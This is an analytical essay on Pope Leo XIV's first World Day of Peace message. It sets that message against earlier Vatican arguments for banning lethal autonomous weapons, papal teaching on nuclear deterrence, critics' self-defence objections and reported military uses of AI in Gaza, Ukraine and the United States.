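# Pope Leo XIV's 2026 World Day of Peace message on disarmament and military AI

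## Vatican positions on autonomous weapons before Leo XIV, 2013 to early 2025

Each year the pope writes a message for the World Day of Peace, a Catholic observance on 1 January. He addresses it to everyone, and Vatican diplomats hand it to governments. Pope Paul VI (1967), in *For the Observance of a Day of Peace*, asked "all men of good will" to keep 1 January 1968 as a day of peace and hoped they would repeat it every year. Leo XIV, who became pope in May 2025, issued his first message for the day on 18 December 2025, condemning leaders who leave decisions about life and death to machines. Vatican diplomats had been making that complaint since 2013, mostly at disarmament meetings in Geneva, and Leo's predecessor Francis took it up towards the end of his life.

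A peace message ranks well below the most solemn papal documents. The Catholic broadcaster EWTN lists the types in order of weight, with the encyclical third and addresses and homilies further down. An encyclical is a letter from the pope, mainly to the bishops but also to Catholics and people generally. According to Catholic World Report's *Why do popes issue papal documents and what are they?*, it belongs to his everyday teaching authority (the "ordinary magisterium") and is more than his opinion. The yearly peace message is also Catholic social teaching but has less doctrinal weight than an encyclical. Vatican departments write and sign doctrinal notes, and the pope approves them.

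EWTN cites the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, for the rule that a pope's mind shows in how often he repeats a doctrine as well as in the rank of the document. That rule matters here because the Vatican spoke about autonomous weapons repeatedly before 2025, nearly always in speeches, working papers and messages.

The Church conducts diplomacy through the Holy See, its central government, which joins treaties and keeps permanent observers at the United Nations in New York and Geneva. An observer can speak in UN debates but cannot vote in the General Assembly. The Holy See has a stronger position in the talks on autonomous weapons because it is a party to the treaty under which they take place.

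### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a similar definition, but states have not agreed on a legal one. The UN calls these weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. The first weapon of this kind was the landmine, according to Crux's *Killer robots will make war even more inhumane, Vatican official says* (2018).

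The Holy See's mission in Geneva offered its own definitions of an autonomous weapon in papers collected in *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person* (de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi, 2021). In April 2015 the mission defined one narrowly, as an armed system that can adopt behaviour its user neither foresaw nor prescribed. A year later it widened the definition to any weapon that identifies, selects and acts on a target without human supervision. It also proposed sorting such systems by how much supervision they have, how predictable they are, and how well their users know the place where they operate. The mission was not worried about an unarmed robot with predictable behaviour in a known space, but it was worried about a robot that could reprogram itself inside a nuclear power station, even if that robot was unarmed.

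The mission also wrote in 2015 that its proposed ban targeted lethal force combined with a possible loss of effective human control, not autonomy as such. It noted that some merely automatic weapons might also meet that description.

The treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including one on blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. They adopted a first mandate to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013, held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, and then agreed to set up a more formal Group of Governmental Experts.

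The talks moved slowly. In their fifth year, Human Rights Watch (2018), which wanted a new protocol banning fully autonomous weapons by the end of 2019, complained that the pace had "not been impressive". By December 2021 most states favoured legal limits. But *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (Zengarini, 2021) reported that resistance from a few countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia, had slowed the work, and the experts could not agree on a way forward.

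### How the position developed

The Holy See came to autonomous weapons through its concern about drones. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, its representative in Geneva, spoke mostly about remotely piloted aircraft in his speech of 14 November 2013, *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones* (Tomasi, 2013). He argued that drone operators decide about lives thousands of kilometres away, often without enough training or time to think, and cited a study in which nearly 30 percent of drone pilots suffered burnout. He discussed autonomous weapons only in his opening lines, where he said that automated systems cannot make moral judgements over life and death and supported the proposed CCW mandate.

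Six months later, at the first expert meeting, Archbishop Tomasi devoted his whole statement to autonomous weapons (full text in Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi*, 2014). He said that well-programmed machines could not truly replace humans in decisions over life and death. In November 2014, the Holy See (2014) said the issue extended beyond the CCW and asked states to consider its scientific, cultural and economic aspects as well as its military ones.

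By April 2016 the mission was asking for a prohibition on the development and use of autonomous weapons. Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, who now spoke for it, noted that states had mostly restricted weapons, such as chemical weapons and landmines, only after human tragedies, and argued that this time they could act beforehand. He made the case again at two CCW meetings in 2018. Glatz reported in *Vatican official* that in November of that year he urged the treaty's parties to prohibit the weapons before they became "the reality of tomorrow's warfare".

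In December 2021 the Holy See submitted a working paper to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, *Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3). At the same conference Monsignor John Putzer, the mission's chargé d'affaires, asked for treaty negotiations, for a moratorium on development and use in the meantime, and for an international organisation to share the peaceful uses of AI among all states. Zengarini gives his account of the "adequate, meaningful, and consistent" human supervision that the Holy See wanted:

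- Adequate supervision preserves ethical principles and compliance with the laws of war.
- Meaningful supervision keeps the human person as the point of reference even where no specific law applies.
- Consistent supervision means that a weapon can at no time contradict the purpose its human authority has prescribed.

Two years later, Pope Francis (2023) repeated the formula in *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, his message for 1 January 2024, calling for human oversight of weapon systems with the same three adjectives. He also proposed a binding treaty on AI in general, but did not ask for a ban on autonomous weapons. He called for one on 14 June 2024, when he addressed the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, at its summit in southern Italy. Pope Francis (2024), in *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*, urged the leaders to reconsider the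 development of these weapons and "ultimately ban their use", adding that "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

In Geneva on 26 August 2024, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, Tomasi's latest successor, based much of his speech to states on the pope's G7 address. *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero* (Balestrero, 2024) calls for a "solid legally binding instrument" and, until states have one, an immediate moratorium on development and use. Putzer had asked for both in 2021. Balestrero said the pace of the technology made the matter urgent, and he found it "profoundly distressing" that battlefields were becoming testing grounds for new weapons. In New York, the Holy See also backed the UN Secretary-General's recommendation that states conclude a treaty by 2026.

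Pope Francis wanted states to ban the use of autonomous weapons and to "reconsider" their development. His diplomats went slightly further and wanted development to stop as well.

The Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note on AI, on 28 January 2025, two weeks after Francis approved it. Six of its 117 paragraphs (nos. 98 to 103) deal with war. Most of their content on autonomous weapons comes from Francis, but the departments widened the subject. They took seriously the fear of some AI researchers that such technology could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity (no. 101), although they judged misuse by malicious people the more immediate danger (no. 102). They also asked for the highest level of ethical scrutiny for all AI in armaments, autonomous or not (no. 103).

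### The five standing arguments

Every one of these texts argues that a machine is not a moral agent. Pope Francis put it most plainly in the 2024 peace message, writing that autonomous weapons "can never be morally responsible subjects". In a March 2024 speech, Balestrero said that machines are "objects and not subjects" and cannot think, feel, decide or answer for what they do (reported in Merlo 2024, *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons*).

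At the G7, Pope Francis explained the underlying distinction between choosing and deciding. A machine makes a technical choice among several possibilities, using fixed criteria or statistical inference. A human being can also decide, and an ethical decision considers the outcomes, the values at stake and the duties that follow from those values. On this view, killing requires an ethical decision, so a machine must not kill because it can only choose.

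In the 2014 speech that Vatican Radio published, Tomasi addressed the argument that results matter more than agency, and that software might obey the laws of war more consistently than soldiers because it does not panic or take revenge. He said that even if an "ethical governor" (software meant to keep a weapon within the law) could work, it would not be sufficient, because no human being would be meaningfully involved in the decision to kill. He added that people are innately averse to taking life, and that this aversion sometimes leads them to show mercy in war.

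In its 2015 paper, published in the collection by de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi, the mission addresses the point about revenge. It argues that an officer with serious legal training and a sense of human values can reduce the barbarity of war. It adds that a machine might detect distress on a face and imitate sympathy, but that real empathy means being moved by another person's misery.

The reply about the officer is the weaker one because a well-trained officer is the best case of a human combatant, whereas the objection concerns the frightened, ordinary one. The mission also called its claim "demonstrable" without demonstrating it. Tomasi's main point is stronger, since it does not depend on how well the software performs. But the Holy See would then forbid a machine even if it would kill fewer civilians, and some people would die who might have lived. Tomasi conceded that human beings apply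 compassion imperfectly in the heat of war, but he did not discuss this consequence.

The Holy See also doubts that software could obey the law, because it considers judgement more than calculation. It made this argument most fully in the 2015 paper. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain. Anyone applying these rules has to interpret both the purpose of the rule and which features of the situation matter. Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas called this skill prudence and held that it grows out of experience. The mission compared the soldier with a judge, who fills gaps in the law and sometimes breaks the letter of a rule to preserve its spirit. It asked how anyone could program a system to break its own rules. In 2016 it granted for the sake of argument that a machine might tell a combatant from a civilian,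 but maintained that proportionality involves concepts nobody can quantify.

This is probably the argument that technical progress could most easily weaken. The mission assumed that even a machine able to reprogram itself would still follow rules. Systems that learn from examples now handle many vague concepts that no programmer wrote down as a rule. Whether they do so well enough for war is an empirical question, and the answer may change. The part of the argument that concerns intention is less vulnerable. In 2018, Crux reported, Jurkovič brought up "double effect", the Catholic principle that one may pursue a good end despite an unintended bad effect if there is a proportionate reason. That test depends on the intention of the person who acts, which a machine does not gain by recognizing targets better.

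Tomasi made a stronger claim about responsibility than the mission did, but the mission's was more convincing. In 2014 he spoke of an "accountability vacuum" in which it would be impossible to hold anyone sufficiently accountable for violations. In its 2015 paper, the mission argued that the authority that sends the machine stays responsible, on the legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself, but can deny responsibility by blaming a software bug, a design fault or scrambled communications. The prospect of impunity then makes the weapon attractive for uses such as targeted killings. In 2016 the mission added that commanders who expect to escape blame may take less care to spare civilians. The mission's argument supports strict rules on record-keeping and liability about as well as it supports a ban.

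*Antiqua et Nova* best states the claim that autonomous weapons make war easier to start. In no. 99 the Vatican departments set it against just war teaching, the Catholic conditions for using force, which include that war must be a last resort. Tomasi had argued in 2014 that a government that loses no soldiers suffers less political damage at home and so has one less reason to hesitate. He accepted that a state may legitimately want to protect its own forces. He had already raised the same worry about drones in 2013, and it applies to any weapon that keeps the attacker out of danger, though autonomy makes it more pressing.

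The mission's main discussion of the danger of an arms race is in its 2016 paper, also in the collection by de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi. It argued that computing and robotics advance so fast that no balance of forces would last, and each side would keep seeking a new advantage. Tomasi had said that smaller states and armed groups probably could not develop complex autonomous weapons themselves but could copy them without great difficulty once larger states had developed them. The mission wrote that the balance of nuclear terror had already "shown its limits" and that research on lethal autonomous weapons continued "a logic that bears no fruit".

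## The message of December 2025 and its case for disarmament

Leo took the title of his first peace message from his first words as pope. On 8 May 2025, he greeted the crowd from the balcony of St Peter's with "Peace be with you all!", the risen Christ's greeting to his disciples (Leo XIV, 2025, *First “Urbi et Orbi” Blessing of the Holy Father Leo XIV*). He called Christ's peace "unarmed and disarming, humble and persevering". He also introduced himself as a son of Saint Augustine, the North African bishop (354–430) after whom his religious order is named.

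On 26 August the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development (2025), the Vatican department for social questions, announced the phrase as the theme for 2026 and explained both adjectives. An unarmed peace is "not based on fear, threats or weapons", and a disarming one can resolve conflicts, open hearts and create trust.

Leo signed the text on 8 December and the Vatican released it on 18 December. The Vatican added Russian and Ukrainian to the usual eight languages because of the war in Ukraine, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Pope blasts 'irrationality' of military deterrence in first annual peace message* (2025), an Associated Press story. Leo also planned to give signed copies to visiting heads of state throughout 2026, in addition to the usual delivery to governments, according to Catholic News Service's *Pope urges people to protect, cultivate even smallest signs of peace,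 hope* (2025).

Czerny, Greco and colleagues (2025) presented the message to journalists in *Conferenza Stampa di presentazione del Messaggio per la Giornata Mondiale della Pace*. Cardinal Michael Czerny heads the department that had announced the theme, and Tommaso Greco teaches philosophy of law at the University of Pisa. The other two speakers had lived through political violence. Pero Miličević, a parish priest in Mostar, survived a massacre in the Bosnian war as a child. Maria Agnese Moro is the daughter of Aldo Moro, the former Italian prime minister whom the Red Brigades, a left-wing terrorist group, kidnapped and killed in 1978.

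### Peace as present, unarmed and disarming

*Peace be with you all* (Leo XIV, 2025) opens with a short greeting, followed by an argument in three parts. Nine of its fifteen notes cite Augustine, John XXIII (pope from 1958 to 1963) or Francis, three each. Only one note cites a source outside the Church, a research institute's figures on arms spending.

Leo begins by claiming that peace already exists, because Christ gave it at Easter and people keep it alive even "where only rubble remains". He uses this claim to answer the charge of naivety, arguing that those who call a hopeless account of the world "realistic" have lost their sense of realism because they leave out the good that people still do. Greco similarly said that people can protect a peace they already have, while one on the horizon may prove unreachable.

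Leo relies here on a sermon by Augustine, which he cites three times. Augustine tells his community that anyone who wants to draw others to peace must have it first, and that having it takes no effort. That is plausible if peace is a disposition, but peace between two states needs the consent of both, and Augustine's lines do not help when one refuses.

Leo calls this peace unarmed because Jesus was unarmed. Jesus told those who would defend him by force, "Put your sword back into its sheath" (John 18:11). Leo adds that the disciples, Peter first among them, objected to this nonviolence, and that it still causes unease. He asks Christians to bear witness to it together, mindful of the violence in which they have been complicit. This instruction is for believers, but a few paragraphs later Leo criticises defence budgets. He never explains how the same rule comes to apply to government ministers,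 who are responsible for other people's lives.

Leo argues that when people treat peace as a distant ideal, they stop being shocked by war, and aggression spreads until citizens may even blame their rulers for not being prepared enough to fight. He sees this happening in schools, universities and the media, where campaigns "spread a perception of threats" and crowd out the memory of the twentieth century's millions of victims. He draws on a warning from *Gaudium et Spes*, the Second Vatican Council's document on the Church in the modern world, that new weapons expose their owners to the risk of committing crimes and that one atrocity leads to worse. He applies this warning to military AI and to leaders who leave decisions about life and death to machines.

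The third part opens with "Goodness is disarming" and "Perhaps this is why God became a child." Leo argues that defencelessness can change the person who encounters it, and that nothing changes people as much as a child does. In support, he cites a letter Francis wrote to the newspaper *Corriere della Sera* in March 2025, weeks before his death, on how human fragility makes people see more clearly what endures and what passes.

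The only evidence for this claim came from the two witnesses at the press conference. Miličević was seven when a Bosnian army unit attacked his village, Doljani, on 28 July 1993 and killed 39 people, including his father. He spent seven months in a prison camp with his mother and several of his siblings. He said he had felt anger, and that he came to understand the need for forgiveness after he became a priest in 2012 and began hearing confessions. Moro described mediated meetings, which began about fifteen years ago, with people who had taken part in the armed struggle of the 1970s and 1980s, some of them connected with her father's case. She had thought of the pain as hers alone, and she began to see them as fully human when she heard about theirs.

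Both accounts are moving, and they support Leo's view of what can happen between enemies once the violence is over. Neither shows a defenceless person stopping an attacker; in Doljani, the attackers killed Miličević's aunt on the threshold of her own house.

### Integral disarmament

Leo credits John XXIII with being the first pope to advocate "integral disarmament", the idea that people can abolish arms only if they also give up fear and hostility. The source is no. 113 of *Pacem in Terris*, an encyclical on peace that the Vatican (1963) published in April of that year. In its English text, disarmament must be "thoroughgoing and complete, and reach men's very souls", or nobody will be able to stop the arms race. Francis had already quoted the same passage in 2017.

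John XXIII argued that when one country adds to its forces, others add to theirs, because everyone believes that only a balance of arms keeps the peace (no. 110). Scrapping weapons doesn't change that belief, so the weapons come back. He therefore wanted governments to replace the balance of arms with mutual trust. In *Presentation of the Message for the World Day of Peace 2026*, Czerny (2025) called fear "the fundamental hindrance to disarmament." Greco went further, concluding that nobody can break a climate of distrust by acting distrustfully.

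Greco's conclusion could mean that one side should disarm first, but John XXIII did not ask for that. In no. 112, he called for states to reduce their stockpiles "all round and simultaneously", under "an effective system of mutual control". Governments want inspections when they do not trust each other, so he evidently expected trust and verification to grow together. Leo quotes the passage about souls but not the one about inspection, which makes his argument look more utopian.

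Leo then turns to the people who could work for peace, beginning with religious believers, because it has become common to drag faith into politics "to bless nationalism" and to justify violence. He calls this blasphemy, without naming any country or church, and asks believers to refute it mainly by the way they live. Instead, he wants prayer, dialogue between religions, and communities that teach people to defuse hostility. He calls such a community a "house of peace," a phrase from his June 2025 speech to the Italian bishops.

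Leo then addresses governments, again quoting John XXIII (no. 118) on trust, sincere negotiation and kept promises as the basis of lasting treaties. He complains that states increasingly violate "hard-won treaties", and he wants stronger "supranational institutions". John XXIII had gone further and argued for a public authority with worldwide power, set up by the consent of all nations (nos. 137 and 138), but Leo does not repeat that proposal. He also names no treaty and sets no target for military spending, so the message contains little that is specific enough for a government to accept or refuse.

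Leo turns last to civil society. He calls for associations, nonviolent participation in public life, and restorative justice of the kind Moro described, all to counter fatalism. Benedict XVI had warned against speaking as if impersonal forces ran the world, and Francis had written that spreading despair is the best way to dominate people. Leo supports the value of joining together by citing *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical, which quotes the line "Two are better than one" from Ecclesiastes. He ends with Isaiah's prophecy that nations will beat their swords into ploughshares.

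### The figures on arms spending

Leo reports that the world spent $2,718 billion on the military in 2024, up 9.4% on the year before and equal to 2.5% of world output. His notes cite the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which estimates every country's military spending each year. *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2024*, a SIPRI fact sheet (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), gives the same figures. It also shows that spending had risen for ten years running and that the 2024 rise was the steepest since at least 1988.

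The 9.4% increase is adjusted for inflation. Dividing $2,718 billion by 1.094 gives about $2,484 billion for 2023 at 2024 prices, so world military spending rose by roughly $234 billion in a year.

The trend Leo described continued in 2025, according to figures published four months after his message. SIPRI (2026) put spending that year at $2,887 billion, again 2.5% of world output. That is 6.2% above the total Leo cited, but the real increase was 2.9%, the smallest since 2021. The rest of the difference comes from prices, exchange rates and revised data. The slowdown came from the United States, whose spending fell by 7.5%, mainly because it approved no new military aid for Ukraine through the defence department's supplementary budget. Spending in the rest of the world rose by 9.2%, and in Europe by 14%. SIPRI also revised the 2024 increase up to 9.7% and that year's share of world output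 down to 2.4%.

It is harder to tell from the numbers whether the trend is wrong. Leo notes that government leaders present higher spending as "a justified response to external threats", and he clearly doubts them. But the total for 2024 includes an estimated $149 billion spent by Russia and $64.7 billion, or 34% of GDP, spent by Ukraine, which Russia had invaded. The world total combines the aggressor's spending with the victim's, so it cannot show how much of the increase goes beyond defence.

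### Deterrence and "the irrationality of relations between nations"

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation, above all with nuclear weapons. Leo XIV writes that the idea "is based on the irrationality of relations between nations", which are built on fear and domination by force when they should be built on law, justice and trust. He uses "irrationality" to describe how states relate to each other, though the Manila Bulletin headline applied it to deterrence itself.

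The distinction matters because defenders of deterrence usually assume a rational enemy, since a threat restrains only someone who weighs the consequences. Leo seems to mean reason in John XXIII's sense. In the Vatican's text of *Pacem in Terris*, John XXIII says states should deal with one another by "right reason", which he explains as truth, justice and sincere cooperation (no. 114). In another English translation, he calls it "contrary to reason", in an atomic age, to think war a suitable way to restore violated rights (no. 127). On this view, two governments can each calculate correctly, each arming because the other might attack, and still be stuck in an irrational relationship, because both would be safer and richer if neither had armed.

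Leo also quotes John XXIII's fear that a chance event could start a nuclear war. The quotation stops just before a sentence in which John XXIII grants that the power of modern weapons "does indeed act as a deterrent" (no. 111). So John XXIII, the pope Leo relies on most here, thought that deterrence worked, at least for the time being, but still wanted nuclear weapons banned.

Later popes moved from tolerating deterrence to condemning it. According to FCIV's *Introduction to Texts of the Catholic Church*, conditional approval reached its high point in a message to the United Nations in June 1982. In *Message of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to the General Assembly*, John Paul II (1982) wrote that deterrence based on balance "may still be judged morally acceptable", provided it was a step towards progressive disarmament and not an end in itself. He added that governments must not be satisfied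 with this minimum, because it always carried a real danger of explosion.

Thirty-five years later Francis (2017), in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the International Symposium*, condemned both the threat to use nuclear weapons and "their very possession". His reasons were the catastrophic effects of any use, the risk of accidental detonation, and the "mentality of fear" that the weapons serve. Davenport (2017), in *Pope Condemns Having Nuclear Weapons*, reported for the Arms Control Association that this was the first time Francis had firmly condemned possession. At Hiroshima two years later, Francis (2019), in *Meeting for Peace*, referred back to that speech and called possession immoral. He also said that "A true peace can only be an unarmed peace", so half of Leo's slogan was already in use.

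Francis observed that the arms race "continues unabated", which can be read as a finding that John Paul II's condition had failed. But his wording is broader, because it makes no exception for a state that keeps its warheads while negotiating in good faith.

In December 2025 Leo attacked the reasoning behind deterrence through "military might" in general, with nuclear weapons as the leading case. He did not repeat Francis's statement that possessing nuclear weapons is immoral, so he was less explicit than Francis about them, but his criticism of other military power was broader. He returned to the subject in his encyclical of May 2026, after which an editorial in the National Catholic Reporter concluded that the old language of deterrence was no longer morally adequate.

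### The objection from self-defence

The obvious objection to disarmament is that an unarmed state invites attack. Raymond Juzaitis stated the premise in Commonweal in March 2025, before Leo's election, when he wrote that nobody would need nuclear weapons in an ideal world, but that ours is not ideal. An aggressor who expects no resistance has less reason to hold back, so arms can prevent a war as well as win one, and a government that gives them up risks its citizens' lives.

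Leo's critics made their case more sharply in spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, in response to his later sermons and posts rather than the peace message. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic convert, objected to a post in which Leo said that no disciple of Christ sides with "those who once wielded the sword and today drop bombs". Vance pointed to the soldiers who liberated France and freed prisoners from the Nazi camps, according to the National Catholic Register's *Does Pope Leo Reject Just-War Teaching?* (2026). An essay in City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, argued that Leo risks disarming statesmen in the face of wickedness. It drew on the Protestant theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, who wrote in 1940 that pacifists who ignore human sin end up preferring tyranny to war.

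President Trump put it more crudely, suggesting on 5 May 2026 that Leo thought it "just fine for Iran to have a nuclear weapon" (America, 2026). This is the opposite of Catholic teaching, since Francis condemned the possession of nuclear weapons by anyone.

Leo has a better answer to Vance and the essay than they allow. The peace message describes a confrontational logic that has gone far "beyond the principle of legitimate defense". That criticism makes sense only if the principle stands. The philosopher Edward Feser told the National Catholic Register that Leo is clearly within the just war tradition, citing a March 2026 speech in which the pope gave the Christian soldier the mission of "defending the weak". Gregory Reichberg, who works on military ethics at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, said that when recent popes condemn "war" without qualification, they mean unjust war, especially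 wars of choice. Francis had also accepted in 2022 that countries may legitimately send weapons to Ukraine. At the press conference, Greco said that choosing peace does not mean leaving the victims of injustice alone.

So Leo is not a pacifist about states, but his text is less clear than his defenders suggest. Just before the phrase about legitimate defence, he regrets that people could come to see it as a fault "not to react to attacks". Yet the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, holds that defence can be a grave duty for anyone responsible for the lives of others (no. 2265). For a government under attack, failing to react may well be a fault. Leo probably had reflexive retaliation in mind, but he did not say so, and a reader in Kyiv could fairly ask whether he also meant self-defence.

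The principle of legitimate defence also does not settle which weapons a state may own. A country can rarely resist an invasion without weapons bought years beforehand, and weapons good enough to repel an attack also tend to deter one. If Leo's objection to deterrence applies to military power in general, it is unclear how a country could arm for its own defence without relying on deterrence. He might reply that the fault lies in building security on fear alone, with no effort at law or negotiation, which would bring him close to John Paul II's position. But John Paul II at least told governments what to do in the meantime, which was to maintain a military balance while negotiating lower levels of arms, with inspections. Francis ruled this out for nuclear weapons, and the peace message offers no substitute to Russia's neighbours, who have to set next year's defence budgets whether or not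 Moscow disarms.

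## What the message says about AI in war

Leo XIV discusses military AI in four sentences near the end of the part on unarmed peace. He claims that AI has worsened the tragedy of armed conflict, and that political and military leaders increasingly "shirk responsibility" as they leave decisions about life and death to machines. He writes that this betrays the humanism on which every civilisation rests, and he blames "enormous concentrations of private economic and financial interests" for pushing states in this direction. He gives no source for these claims, although he documents his figures on arms spending a few paragraphs earlier.

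These sentences follow a quotation from no. 80 of *Gaudium et Spes*. In the quotation, "crimes like these" refers to the destruction of whole cities, which the bishops had just condemned in 1965 in a passage Leo leaves out. They went on to implore government leaders and military advisors to consider their "immense responsibilities" before God and humanity. They were thinking mainly of nuclear weapons, and they could assume that a person would decide whether to use them. Leo repeats their appeal, which can work only if someone with a conscience makes the decision, and then describes leaders who have passed the decision on.

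Leo puts "delegated" in quotation marks, presumably because he doubts that anyone can really delegate such a decision to a machine. In the Vatican's view, a machine, unlike a subordinate, can neither accept a duty nor answer for it later.

### "Betrayal" in English, "spiral" in Italian

The Vatican's bulletin marks the Italian text of the message, *La pace sia con tutti voi* (Leo XIV, 2025), as the original. The Italian has *una spirale distruttiva*, a destructive spiral, where the English has a "destructive betrayal". It also refers to a *processo di deresponsabilizzazione*, a process in which leaders lose their responsibility, or their sense of it, because of the growing delegation to machines. In the English, leaders shirk responsibility.

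The French, Spanish, Portuguese and Polish versions stay close to the Italian on both points. The Arabic has a destructive whirlpool and a lightening of leaders' responsibility. The German keeps the spiral but makes leaders more active by having them hand over their responsibility to machines. No other version has an equivalent of the English "betrayal" or "shirk".

The English text is therefore harsher. To shirk is to dodge a duty on purpose, and to betray is to break faith, so in English, leaders are accused of a moral fault. In Italian, the loss of responsibility results from delegation, which could happen to a conscientious general who adopted the software because his enemy had. He is not excused, since somebody still does the delegating and Leo has just reminded commanders of their duties. But the Italian claim can be supported by evidence about effects alone, without the evidence about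 motives that an accusation of shirking needs.

The English also loses a connection with the council. The bishops feared that modern weapons would push people to worse atrocities through "an inexorable chain of events", which is much like a spiral. In Italian, the quotation from the bishops ends with the word *responsabilità*, so *deresponsabilizzazione*, two sentences later, sounds like its reversal. Leo used the spiral image again in a speech at Rome's La Sapienza University on 14 May 2026, when he warned of a "spiral of annihilation" driven by investment in AI and high-tech weapons, according to Fortune's *Pope Leo warns of spiral of annihilation* (2026).

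The English translator may just have been fixing the grammar. The Italian phrase literally means a destructive spiral "of" legal and philosophical humanism, which makes little sense in English. The Portuguese translator had the same problem and added a verb, making the spiral one that "compromises" humanism.

Leo does not define this humanism. Crux's *Pope is reminding the world what it means to be human* (2025) reports that Cardinal Czerny told journalists one strength of the message was that it "doesn't speak about human-ism". He was answering a question about Christian humanism as a political strategy, so he probably meant that Leo was not promoting an ideology. In the AI passage, "humanism" seems to stand for the principle that whoever takes a life must be able to judge the act and answer for it. Leo does not argue for the large historical claim that every civilisation has rested on this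 principle.

He also calls the development unprecedented, which is doubtful. Landmines already kill without anyone choosing the victim, and the Holy See's diplomats had compared autonomous weapons to landmines that October. Software that helps to judge who counts as an enemy is newer.

### What Leo leaves out

Leo does not use the term "autonomous weapons" in the message. He names no weapon, army or company, does not call for a ban or a moratorium, and does not say how much human control would be enough. None of his notes cites Francis's 2024 peace message on AI or *Antiqua et Nova*.

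Leo's diplomats had been much more specific all year. On 22 May 2025, two weeks after his election, the Holy See Mission (2025) to the UN in New York supported a binding treaty prohibiting lethal autonomous weapon systems by 2026. On 25 September the Mission asked the Security Council for a treaty and an immediate moratorium, citing *Antiqua et Nova* on machines' lack of moral judgement.

In October the Holy See's diplomats raised the subject repeatedly in UN disarmament debates. On the 17th the Holy See Mission urged all member states to back a treaty by 2026, before the weapons "cast an even darker shadow on the future". On the 24th it asked for the treaty "by next year" and insisted that states not develop or use the weapons in the meantime. In the same speech it compared the weapons to landmines, which anyone can set off by accident.

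The kind of document Leo was writing explains much of his silence, which was not a retreat. In the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference to present the Message for the World Day of Peace* (2025), Czerny calls the text a meditation that "goes much deeper than policy or strategy". Yet when he commented on the AI passage, Czerny himself made a policy point that Leo had not written, saying that societies need to learn to regulate technological advances.

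The omission was still a missed opportunity. Leo's message was for 1 January 2026, and the Holy See wanted the treaty finished that year. One sentence would have put the request before heads of state who do not read speeches to UN committees.

An advantage of the vague phrase "decisions about life and death" is that it covers software that recommends targets to an officer. Such software is not an autonomous weapon, because a person still orders the attack, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might not apply to it.

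Leo adds a focus on blame to earlier Vatican teaching. Tomasi and his successors had mostly argued from what a machine lacks, such as moral agency, prudence or mercy. Leo writes about the people who use the machine and how delegating decisions to it affects them. The Geneva mission had made a similar point in 2015, when it warned in a technical paper for diplomats that a commander could escape responsibility by blaming a software fault. Leo made the point in a papal message to the whole world. He has kept to the theme since, and the title he chose for the 2027 message ends with "Politics as Preventive Responsibility", according to the Holy See Press Office's *Press Release from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development* (2026).

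The rest largely repeats earlier papal statements. Czerny said that many earlier peace messages had denounced the financial interests behind war, and Leo had complained in June 2025 about money going to "merchants of death".

### Whether leaders are delegating these decisions

Some of the best-known evidence comes from Gaza. For *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system of that name. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that the army knew it was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. In a February 2025 investigation for the Associated Press, Biesecker, Mednick and Burke found that the military's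 use of American AI had risen steeply after the Hamas attack of October 2023.

In Ukraine, machines have taken over a different part of the attack. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar (2025) described drones that lock onto a target and fly the last stretch alone, so they can still strike when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. She put their success rate at 70 to 80 percent, against 10 to 20 percent for drones under manual control. An operator normally picks the target. Attacks in which the weapon itself chose a human target are much harder to confirm, because the wreckage rarely shows whether a person or the weapon made the choice.

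Three weeks after Leo's message, the United States made speed in military AI an official goal. On 9 January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth signed a strategy headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the defence department). The strategy was one of three coordinated memoranda, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). One of Hegseth's projects concerns AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University think the effort will change who holds authority as well as which tools people use. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, they call it "a reconfiguration of decision-making authority".

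American rules do preserve a loosely defined human role. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike, but senior officials must review most new weapons that would attack without an operator's choice. Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The directive is not a statute, so on that wording the board could waive parts of it. That is a reason for concern, but not evidence that the board has done so.

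Defenders of current practice can answer Leo that a person still approves most strikes. The Israeli military told the Associated Press that analysts use AI to help find targets but examine them independently, together with senior officers. Ukrainian pilots usually choose what their drones hit. If that is right, armies use AI to search for targets and steer weapons, but people still decide whether to kill.

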